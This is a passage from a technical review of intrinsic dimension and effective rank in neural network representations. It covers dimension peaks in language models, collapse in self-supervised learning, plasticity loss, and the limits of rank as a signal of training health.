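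Later estimators vary the neighbourhood without discarding points. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced Gride in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. It uses more distant neighbours, and they found it more robust to noise than TwoNN. A typical choice is the ratio of the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours. An older method by Levina and Bickel estimates the dimension at each point from its K nearest neighbours, then averages the estimates. The type of average matters when K is small. With K = 2, the five ratios above give estimates between 1.4 and 10.5. Their arithmetic mean is 4.7, while their harmonic mean is 3.05, the value calculated earlier.

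### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024) applied Gride to every layer of five language models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection of texts, represented each passage by its last token, and analysed the passages in sets of 10,000. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the width. In four of the models it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output was smaller in every model except OLMo, where it was as high as the first.

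Two controls suggest that the peak depends on what the models have learned about language. First, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each text collection, which kept each token's frequency but destroyed grammar and meaning. The dimension stayed low in all layers. Since shuffled text is much less predictable than ordinary text, intrinsic dimension doesn't simply measure how unpredictable the input is. Second, they measured Pythia at several stages of training and found that the peak grew as training went on. They report no peak in untrained models.

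They chose the neighbourhood size by eye, separately for normal and shuffled text, which might have biased the comparison. But neither kind of text consistently had the larger neighbourhood. For Llama, the shuffled text had the larger one on the novels (128 against 32) and the smaller one on Wikipedia (16 against 64). Doubling or halving the neighbourhood also barely changed the curves for normal text.

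To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular property from a layer's representations. Probes for superficial properties, such as the length of a sentence or whether it contained a certain word, became less accurate through the peak. Probes that detected two swapped words, a word that made no sense in context, or two clauses in the wrong order reached or came close to their best accuracy within it. So did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, which also suggests that the model had regrouped them by something other than their surface form. The peak therefore roughly separates layers that represent a passage's wording from layers that represent its grammar and meaning, although the probe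 for particular words tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a word.

The link with performance is less certain. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak began earlier tended to have lower next-token prediction error (a rank correlation of 0.65). Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower error, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant. The 15 points come from only five models, so they aren't independent, and OPT, whose peak is unusually late, could account for much of the first result. Cheng and colleagues say that establishing causation would require removing layers or restricting their dimension.

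### Peaks, valleys and decisions

Representations from the middle layers also work well on practical tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores slightly favours the intermediate ones, but the pattern appeared in several architectures.

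Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers of Pythia, but Skean and colleagues describe a "valley" of compression there. Skean and colleagues took all the tokens of a single prompt and computed the entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of the covariance effective rank without centring. Cheng and colleagues took one token from each of thousands of passages and used distances between neighbours. The tokens within a passage can become more alike while the passages become more varied. Massive activations on the first token could also produce the valley, and samples of last tokens exclude them. The choice of tokens may matter more than the choice between a spectral and a nearest-neighbour measure, since the participation ratio, a spectral measure, also rose towards the middle layers when Chun and colleagues used last tokens from Llama 3.

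Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. They also found a valley in AIM, an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture, and its middle layers were the most useful. In four image models trained in other ways, the representations kept getting more useful towards the last layers.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, asked whether the dimension peak marks the point at which a model settles on an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and estimated the dimension with TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel method. To see which answer each layer favoured, they passed its representation directly to the model's output step. They analysed the residual stream separately from the vector that each layer's feed-forward part adds to it.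 The dimension of the added vectors rose and then fell with depth, and on a set of science questions the sharpest increase in accuracy always came after the peak. The changes were more gradual in the residual stream.

This is weak evidence that the peak marks a decision. When the larger Pythia models solved arithmetic problems without answer options, accuracy began to rise when the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point. The rise in accuracy may therefore follow a peak in one experiment and a trough in another, depending on the task and on which vector the researcher measures. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also tested whether the dimension of the last layer predicted accuracy, as earlier work on image models had suggested. For the Llama family, the correlation varied widely between data sets, and it disappeared when they included all the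 models that beat the baseline.

The position of the peak also depends on the training data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six image-network architectures on four sets of everyday images and seven sets of medical images. On average, the peak came 57% of the way through the network for everyday images and 35% for medical ones, but the two groups overlapped. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and those trained on chest X-rays both peaked at 40%, while networks trained on prostate scans peaked at 5%. The height of the peak was strongly correlated with the intrinsic dimension of the images (0.89) and was roughly twice as large. A low or early peak may therefore mean only that the training data were simple.

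### Local and global dimension

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that image models with lower dimension within small neighbourhoods were more accurate on ImageNet and agreed more closely with the most accurate model. This contrasts with the view of many researchers that a higher dimension is better because a representation with more directions can keep more distinctions. The study Mainly used models from the ConvNeXt family and estimated dimension with the Levina–Bickel method, using neighbourhoods of different sizes. It measured agreement by how well each model's representations could be predicted from those of the most accurate model, and the reverse. Both correlations were statistically significant, and both weakened as the neighbourhoods grew.

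A larger neighbourhood contains more points, so Yu and colleagues checked whether the number of points explained the difference. For each model, they picked an image at random and estimated the dimension using only its 1,000 nearest neighbours. The correlations remained, but they weakened when the team instead used 1,000 images from anywhere in the data set. The results also held, though less strongly, across 51 models from four architecture families.

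Model size could explain much of the link between local dimension and accuracy, because larger models were more accurate and also had lower local dimension (a correlation of −0.756 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). For the comparison across families, Yu and colleagues used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in the earlier analysis, which tends to make correlations look stronger. Their "global" dimension is the same estimator applied to larger neighbourhoods, so its poor predictions are only weak evidence about the participation ratio or RankMe.

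Low local dimension and high global dimension can occur together, and a classifier can benefit from both. Suppose a layer represents photographs of 100 kinds of object as 100 short line segments, each lying along its own axis, far from the origin. Near any one photograph, the representations vary in only one direction, so the local intrinsic dimension is 1. But the averages of the 100 kinds spread equally over 99 directions, so the participation ratio of the whole cloud is about 99. A flat boundary can easily separate any group of kinds from the rest because the averages differ in so many directions. Photographs of the same kind vary in only one direction, so there is little irrelevant variation that could move one across the boundary.

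This example shows that the two views are compatible, but it doesn't prove that real networks work this way. Cheng and colleagues cite some studies that link high dimension to learning from few examples and others that link low dimension to robustness against noise, and they leave reconciling them to future work. Whether low dimension is desirable also depends on the outcome measured. Chou and colleagues found that low dimension within each class was a warning sign for performance on new classes. A network that discards the variation within a class may do well on the classes it was trained on but lack the details it needs to tell new ones apart.

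### More features than dimensions

A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. So even a perfect estimate of a layer's dimension would not be a count of its features.

Two units are enough to store three features if the features rarely occur together. Each feature has a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. Projecting the representation onto a feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero, as a ReLU unit does, gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, half the true strengths. If all three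 are present at equal strength, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition thus uses fewer dimensions but causes interference, which is small as long as few features are active at once.

Wide layers have much more room than narrow ones for directions that barely interfere with each other. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so they are almost perpendicular, and a layer of that width can hold far more than 1,000 such directions with little interference between any two.

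Now suppose that exactly one feature is present at a time in the two-unit layer, that each is equally common and that its strength varies. The points then lie along three evenly spaced lines from the origin. The layer stores three features, but the participation ratio of the cloud after centring is 2, and its intrinsic dimension is 1 everywhere except near the origin. The participation ratio can also be higher than the number of features. If a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, that one feature has a participation ratio of 2. An intrinsic dimension on the order of 10 in Llama therefore doesn't mean that the model works with about ten concepts, and a rise in the middle layers doesn't show that it has added new ones.

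## When does a loss of dimensions mark a failing network?

A loss of dimensions most clearly marks a failing network when it is almost total, because a layer that gives every input nearly the same representation leaves later layers with little information to tell inputs apart. Partial losses are harder to interpret, since a network can work well with very low-dimensional representations or have high-dimensional ones without having learned anything. Researchers treat falling dimension as a bad sign mainly because they have seen it happen as networks failed in self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

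### How agreement leads to collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. A common method for images is to make two altered versions, or views, of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train the network to give both views similar representations. If the loss measures only the distance between the two representations, the network can reduce it to zero by giving every photograph the same representation. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) prove that this constant output remains a perfect solution even if the network must also predict the representations of hidden patches from the visible ones. When every patch has the representation c, a predictor that always outputs c makes no errors.

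Developers therefore also train the network to give different photographs different representations. Contrastive methods push these representations apart by penalising similarity between them. Other methods add a regulariser, an extra loss term that penalises, for example, low variance or strong correlations between units. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that the contrastive push may not prevent a gradual loss of dimensions, because it weakens as the representations become more alike.

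### RankMe and the case for high rank

Without labels, developers had no easy way to tell a useful representation from a collapsed one, since the training loss can be low for both. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe to help tell them apart, and their paper did much to establish the view that representations with lower rank are worse.

Their argument starts from the linear classifier that researchers usually train on a finished representation. Suppose ten classes are equally common, and the classifier should output 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. These targets vary equally along nine directions. If the representations vary along only three directions, a linear classifier's outputs can vary along at most three, so they can account for at most a third of the targets' variance. Adding dimensions raises this limit until there are about as many dimensions as classes.

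However, the argument concerns exact rank, and RankMe is an effective rank. A direction with very little variance barely affects RankMe, but a linear classifier can still use it by giving it a large weight. A low RankMe therefore doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy, and only experiments can show how well it predicts accuracy.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image models with five self-supervised methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Among models trained with the same method, those with higher RankMe scores generally did better. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by accuracy on labelled images lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of cars, for example, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank.

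Later results from Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that changing the training objective can move rank and accuracy in opposite directions. They trained small vision transformers on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and measured the covariance effective rank of a 256-dimensional output. Adding a regulariser to one contrastive model lowered the rank from 167.7 to 87.5 but raised accuracy from 51.6% to 55.0%. A different regulariser gave the highest rank, 248.4, but an accuracy of only 51.1%. Garrido and colleagues advise against comparing ranks across methods, as these results do, but a developer choosing a regulariser has to make such comparisons.

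### Why joint-embedding models collapse

Much of the recent work concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one part or view of an input from another. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a model escapes collapse early in training. It analyses a simplified version with linear layers, near the point where every representation is zero. In each direction, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction target increases the differences between the representations of different inputs (the drive), while another part reduces them (the decay). The ratio of drive to decay, μ, determines whether these differences grow or shrink.

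The growth rate λ in each direction solves the equation λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0, where σ is the strength of the decay and β is the speed at which the network that supplies the targets follows the network in training. If β and σ are both 1 and μ is 2, one solution is positive (0.41), so small differences between inputs grow exponentially. If μ is 0.5 instead, both solutions are negative (−0.29 and −1.71), and the differences shrink toward zero. The number of directions with μ above 1 also limits how many dimensions can emerge as the model leaves the collapsed state.

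According to the theory, the predictor can cause collapse because doubling all its weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, which halves μ. De Melo Costa and colleagues report that experiments with more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary between learning and collapse. In this account, low rank results from an imbalance present from the start, which a developer can correct by changing the predictor or the way the views are made.

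In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found another cause in two JEPA-style models that learn control tasks, such as pushing a block into place. An encoder turns each image into a representation, and a projector transforms it before the regulariser acts. The projector subtracts the average of each batch. Adding the same vector to every encoder representation therefore doesn't change the projector's output, so no loss computed on that output can shrink a component that all inputs share. Differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the representations' total squared size at the start of training, and still only 3–5% after one pass through the data with a standard regulariser.

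Sun and colleagues added a loss term that acts directly on the encoder when its representations vary less than the projector's output requires. With ten random seeds per condition, five runs collapsed without the term and none collapsed with it. The model's success rate on the control tasks rose from 31.9% to 65.0%, and the encoder's effective rank rose from 14.5 to 52.7. This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation, but the term changed more than rank, because it also removed most of the shared component.

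The most severely collapsed runs in the same study had the highest effective ranks. When Sun and colleagues trained the model without any regulariser, all ten runs collapsed, and differences between inputs made up less than a millionth of the total squared size. Yet the encoder's effective rank was 69.4. Effective rank depends only on how the variance is divided among directions, so once the real differences have disappeared, it measures the spread of numerical noise. It therefore can't be used to detect collapse without first checking that there is enough variation to measure.

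More variation in the representations doesn't always improve performance. Sun and colleagues also tried a term that rewarded variation in the encoder throughout training, whether or not the projector needed it. In two of 15 runs, the representations varied widely but the success rate fell below 30%.

### Rank and the loss of plasticity

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards, and what it has to learn keeps changing. Many systems train a network to estimate future reward. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next situation, so the targets change as the estimates change.

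In 2021, Kumar and colleagues reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the rank of a deep reinforcement learning network's features fell during training, along with its performance. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* that networks trained on a series of changing targets became worse at fitting new ones. A regulariser that preserved features from the start of training helped, notably in a video game where rewards are rare.

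Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline outside reinforcement learning, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy could fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Loss of plasticity was accompanied by falling rank, larger weights and more inactive units, so the correlation with rank doesn't show which change caused the loss.

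The link between rank and performance also proved unreliable. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre and colleagues studied networks that learn from fixed records of past behaviour. They found that rank and performance were associated only in restricted settings, and that the association disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. Such a correlation can arise even if rank doesn't affect performance. For example, if a high learning rate lowers both, they will fall together in any experiment that varies only the learning rate.

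More recent work has not settled the question. In 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no consistent marker of plasticity loss in language models, but they did not track rank. A study that deliberately collapsed small language models offers more direct evidence on how losing dimensions is connected to losing the ability to learn.

### A collapse caused by depth

A transformer's attention heads mix information by averaging over tokens, which makes the tokens' representations more alike with each repetition. Skip connections counteract this by carrying each token's own vector forward in the residual stream. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) weakened the skip connections in models with 12 and 24 layers and about 9 to 11 million parameters. After 1,500 normal training steps, they gradually reduced the share of the incoming vector that each skip connection passed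 on, from 100% to 2%, over another 1,500 steps.

The token representations in the last layer then collapsed onto almost a single direction. Their centred stable rank fell from about 8 to below 1.5, and the models' loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would have a loss of 7.64, so the collapsed models had lost nearly all their ability to use context.

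In the main experiment, eight networks settled into this state. Hofmann and Mäder trained copies of each for another 4,000 steps with the skip connection still weak. None of the untreated copies recovered. Nor did any of the copies trained with an added loss, which failed in 0 of 8 cases for each of five treatments:

- a penalty on low rank, whose push fades as the rank approaches one, at normal strength and at four times that strength
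- a "hinge" term, whose push does not fade, at the same two strengths
- a penalty on similarity between pairs of tokens

A repetition with ten new collapsed networks gave the same result.

The hinge term failed because hardly any of its gradient reached the weights that needed to change. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, was not too small overall. It was typically about 9% as large as that of the main task and 28 times as large as the penalty's. To make tokens distinct again, the model had to change the query and key weights, which determine how much each token attends to the others. Attention outputs a weighted average of token vectors, so if all the vectors are the same, the average is the same however they are weighted. Changing where a token attends then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient on the query and key weights is almost zero. In 17 of 18 collapsed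 networks, it was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones.

The hinge term raised the stable rank in the first layer to 8 or 9, but the rank fell back to between 1.6 and 2.7 in the middle layer. Each layer averaged away the differences it received from the previous one.

When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connection, the rank recovered in all 8 networks, and in all 10 when they repeated the experiment. Restoring the connection to full strength at once increased the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million or more, before training had changed any weights. Most of these networks then recovered their rank through training.

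Recovery required a much stronger skip connection than the one at which the collapse had begun. All the networks were still healthy when the connection had been weakened to 10%, but only 2 of 8 recovered when it was raised back to 10%. Seven recovered at 30%, and all eight did at 60%. Delay also made recovery harder. Four of the five 24-layer networks recovered when the connection returned to 30% immediately, but none did after a delay of 500 steps or more. Ten further networks showed a similar pattern. Something about the collapsed state therefore gets worse with time, but Hofmann and Mäder did not identify what.

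These results suggest that the loss of dimensions was both a symptom of the failure and part of its cause. The weak skip connection made the tokens alike, which removed the gradient that could have made them distinct again. Raising the rank would not necessarily fix such a network. The skip connection was still weak and worked against the added losses, and Hofmann and Mäder do not claim that such losses fail in general. Sun and colleagues' term could repair nearly collapsed models because it acted directly on the encoder, bypassing the projector that blocked the other losses. In both studies, a repair worked when the gradient could reach the weights responsible for the problem.

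A second experiment showed that networks can recover from an equally low stable rank when it has a different cause. Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connection intact in eight healthy networks and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received a usable gradient. All eight networks recovered their rank without treatment after 1,110 to 3,540 steps. When the learning rate was multiplied by 32, the rank rose steadily afterwards but had not fully recovered after 4,000 steps.

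A network could fully recover its rank and still have a higher loss than a healthy one. Networks rescued by restoring the skip connection ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 above that of healthy networks, perhaps partly because they had missed useful training while collapsed. After the burst of high learning rate, the gap was 0.86 to 1.04. Among the eight networks that recovered from the smaller burst, those with a larger initial loss gap tended to take longer to recover (a rank correlation of 0.79), while the size of the gradient on the query and key weights was almost unrelated to recovery time (−0.10).

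### Why one threshold is not enough

A stable rank close to 1 meant severe damage in those language models, but it can also occur in a network that works well. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) reports on 192 convolutional networks without skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10. One reached 90.35% accuracy on test images with a stable rank of about 1.05 to 1.19, meaning that a single direction accounted for 84–95% of the activations' squared size. Its effective rank, computed with the same entropy formula as RankMe, was at least 10.4, so many weaker directions remained.

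One possible explanation is that Gowda and Mittal did not centre the data. In a layer whose activations are never negative, the average activation can be by far the largest direction, but a classifier can use only the weaker directions.

Gowda and Mittal therefore combined two measures. They classify a network as destructively collapsed if its stable rank reaches 1.05 or less during training and is still that low at the end, and its final effective rank is 1.5 or less. All 41 convolutional networks that met this criterion had an accuracy of about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The successful network with low stable rank did not meet the criterion because its final effective rank was above 1.5.

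However, the criterion missed 18 other convolutional networks that learned nothing, because their stable rank stayed above 1.5 throughout. All were 32 layers deep, and their gradients had vanished. Their rank stayed high because training had never changed them much.

The timing of the loss also matters. In a larger experiment, Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce the output of a fixed matrix and grouped them by how the layer with the lowest rank developed.

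| Course of training | Share of runs | Runs with a final training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank above 1.5 throughout | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Fell to 1.5 or below, then recovered | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| Low at the end, but not destructively collapsed | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| Destructively collapsed | 27.1% | 0.9% |

An alarm at the first drop to 1.5 would have flagged the most successful group. It would also have flagged most of Hofmann and Mäder's healthy language models, since 24 of 26 control runs dipped below 1.5 during the first 160 steps and then recovered on their own.

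In a set of 6,804 runs, all 2,846 destructively collapsed networks already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less after the first training step. Half the runs deliberately used starting weights with a rank of one. The criterion therefore identifies networks that never recovered from a bad starting state, and its success here is little evidence that it would detect damage that develops later.

A network's architecture and training settings also predicted success better than its final rank did. Gowda and Mittal measured how often a prediction method rated a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Final rank alone did so 77% of the time, compared with 95% for architecture and training settings alone. Adding the group from the table raised the latter figure to 97%.

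A network with a moderately lower rank can perform better than one with a higher rank. When Sun and colleagues trained one of their models on four control tasks together, the version with an encoder effective rank of 48.0 succeeded in 71.6% of attempts, while the version with a rank of 54.0 succeeded in 63.0%. The versions used different regularisers, so the comparison doesn't show that lower rank helped. Sun and colleagues also audited sudden drops in rank and note that these can occur without any loss of task success. Wang found that damage from repeated training examples can raise rank, so no minimum rank would catch every failure.

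### Predicting failure on unfamiliar classes

Chou and colleagues found that a low effective dimension within each familiar class, measured in the last layer before the output, is a warning sign that a network will do poorly on unfamiliar classes. Unlike the participation ratio, their effective dimension gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Low utility, their second main marker, is also a bad sign. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 if a network squeezes each class into a single point.

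Both markers come from a formula for how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose one projects the representations onto randomly chosen directions. The number of directions needed for an even chance that the classes remain separable is

N = P × D / (U × (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, U the utility and R the spread within each class relative to the distance of its centre. With two classes, a spread of 1 and a utility of 0.9, an effective dimension of 10 gives N ≈ 11.1. Reducing the dimension to 5 lowers N to 5.6, so the familiar classes become easier to separate. The same reduction is a warning sign for unfamiliar classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that such a network has become too specialised and relies on a small set of features that happen to work for the classes it knows.

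The markers are meaningful only for trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar images. Networks with random weights also have high effective dimension, but they generalise poorly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The ordinary participation ratio of each class was also a strong predictor in these experiments, which means that much of the signal doesn't depend on the more elaborate measure.

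The markers' 73% success rate on published image models comes from 126 comparisons across 14 of the 20 architectures tested and nine new datasets. The markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons (81%) for the 11 convolutional architectures, but in only 12 of 27 (44%) for the three vision transformers, including 5 of 18 for the two largest. Three architectures are too few to establish that the markers fail for transformers in general, but these results give developers little reason to rely on them when choosing between two versions of a vision transformer.

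## When does a dimension reading mislead, and can a monitor correct for it?

A training setting can raise or lower a network's effective dimensionality without making the network better or worse. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found many misleading readings among 108 small language models. Damage can also raise the dimension, which a developer watching for collapse would mistake for a good sign. Wang found such damage and tested a monitor that reacts to changes in either direction.

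### The effective rank of a weight matrix

Most of the measures discussed so far use activations. Kulkarni and colleagues chiefly studied weights, specifically the unembedding matrix, which turns a language model's final representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In their models this matrix has 50,304 rows, one per token, and between 64 and 768 columns, one per unit. They applied RankMe's entropy formula to its singular values and divided the result by the largest possible value, so a matrix that uses all its directions equally scores 100%. The calculation needs no input text, so neither the choice of tokens nor massive activations can affect it.

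The effective rank of the unembedding matrix can't stand in for a measurement of activations, because it showed little correlation with the effective rank of the final representations. Models with a higher effective rank in the matrix tended to have a lower loss on text like their training data (a rank correlation of −0.70), while models with a higher effective rank in their representations tended to have a higher loss (0.77). Much of this came from differences in model size and amount of training data. After a simple linear correction for both, the correlations shrank to −0.21 and −0.01.

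### How training settings move rank and loss

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 18 versions of a model at each of six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters excluding the embeddings. The versions differed in the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens), the learning rate and how far it fell by the end of training. They also differed in batch size, the number of passages used for each weight update, and in weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

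The best models often had a high effective rank, but many models did not fit this pattern. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest rank, and many models trained on little text in large batches had a high rank but a poor loss.

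Varying one setting at a time showed why rank and loss can come apart.

| Change in training | Effective rank of the matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls at first, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | Rises | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
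| More training text | Rises | Better |

Only more training text reliably improved both. But Kulkarni and colleagues also increased the batch size from 32 to 512 as they added text, to keep the number of training steps manageable, so the larger batches may explain part of the rise in rank. They suggest that in small batches the most common tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions.

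A change to the architecture had a similar effect. Using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output raised the effective rank at all three sizes tested, but it made the loss slightly worse at 4 million parameters (from 6.68 to 6.78) and slightly better at 75 million (from 4.62 to 4.59).

When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, the correlation between rank and loss weakened from −0.70 to −0.13 in one of their tables and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, computation and amount of text didn't make it more accurate. Rank could still affect loss, because if large batches improved a model by raising its rank, controlling for batch size would hide that effect. But developers know their own training settings, so for them the rank would have added almost nothing to a forecast of the loss.

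The largest models may be an exception. After controls, the correlation was −0.48 and statistically significant in the 75-million-parameter models, compared with 0.02 in the 4-million-parameter models. With only 18 models per size, this could be chance, but the correlation tended to strengthen with model size. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that their small models more often trained with batches that were too large, which kept the rank high while the loss got worse. Their results therefore don't show how strong the correlation would be in models with billions of parameters.

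### Saturation and quantisation

Earlier studies had attributed saturation, a late rise in loss that affects small Pythia models, to low rank. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained OLMo-14M, which has the same configuration as Pythia-14M except that the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer run in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose towards the end of training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. OLMo-14M showed neither change. When the researchers then trained OLMo-14M on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, its effective rank gradually fell much lower, but its loss did not rise.

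A low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. It could still contribute, because the low-rank version of OLMo-14M trained on less text and might have deteriorated later. Whether the rank falls suddenly or gradually may matter more than how low it is, but three training runs can't establish that.

Rank was no better at predicting how the 108 models would perform on new tasks. Ordinary loss predicted their loss on programming code better than rank did. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the models further on Python, neither rank nor the earlier loss reliably predicted the result. The models with weak weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, tended to keep the lowest loss on the original kind of text.

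Models with low effective rank did tend to suffer more from quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Some 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but quantisation damaged them severely. At that size, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as rank fell, while the pattern was less consistent at 75 million parameters. The link remained after controlling for training settings, but it was weak (−0.21 on familiar text and −0.22 on code). One plausible reason for the link is that when a few directions dominate the matrix, rounding errors can obscure the weaker directions that separate less common tokens.

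Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping a training run because its effective rank is falling, and against using effective rank to compare models trained with different settings. A monitor that follows a single run largely avoids the second problem, since most of the settings stay fixed. Whoever uses it still has to know whether damage will raise or lower the reading.

### Damage that raises the dimension

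Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B in four ways, each for 1,000 steps with three random seeds. The healthy runs used varied instructions and a standard learning rate. The others used a learning rate 15 times as high, only one type of instruction, or the eight repeated examples described earlier. Wang measured last-layer activations on 256 held-out passages, after scaling every token vector to the same length.

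| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | Lower than healthy | 183 |
| One type of instruction | 2.59 | 816 | 179 |

With repeated examples, the most damaged models had the highest readings in all three seeds. The high learning rate lowered centred RankMe and the number of axes needed to hold 95% of the variance. It raised covariance effective rank slightly, but by no more than the expected variation between seeds. Wang does not count the runs with one type of instruction as damaged, because their loss rose by only 2%.

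The dimension rose because the variance became more evenly spread across directions. During training on repeated examples, the variance along the largest axis fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 649.6 to 820.3. The largest axis's share of the total fell from 13.1% to 9.1%, and the variance in all other directions combined grew by about a third. A more even spread raises effective dimensionality whether or not the extra variation helps the model predict text. Wang observed this redistribution but did not identify its cause.

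Dispersion also made the tokens less alike. For vectors scaled in this way, the average cosine similarity is 1 minus the ratio of total variance to the layer's width (1,024), so it fell from about 0.37 to 0.20. It was the only measure that moved in the same direction, downwards, in all three altered kinds of training, but it poorly indicated how bad the damage was. It fell by 7.8 standard deviations with the high learning rate, which raised the loss by 0.62, and by 7.5 with one type of instruction, which raised the loss by only 0.06.

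### Other cases of rising and falling dimension

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, found a similar rise using the participation ratio. They trained TinyLlama-1.1B on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs, until its training loss was almost zero. Its loss on held-out text rose sharply, and the participation ratio of its last layer increased by about 81. The ratio fell slightly in layers 11 to 21, so a monitor on those layers would have suggested collapse.

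The overfitted model also wrote less repetitive text when it always chose the most probable next token, with the rate of repeated word pairs falling from 59% to 14%. Li and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, but their result shows that a model can get worse at predicting held-out text and still improve at something its users may want. The "damage" in Wang's runs, likewise, may not have made those models worse in every way.

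Forgetting can also lower the dimension. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that was trained further on time series. Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 while its predictions of text got worse.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) used simulated images, each determined by two known shape values and a known energy value, apart from random graininess. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how accurately a simple linear model could recover these values from a self-supervised network's representations. In nine of ten runs, accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, while RankMe generally kept rising and the training loss kept falling. The networks had made one combination of the three values hard to read while keeping other combinations readable. A measure of overall spread can miss this loss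 of specific information.

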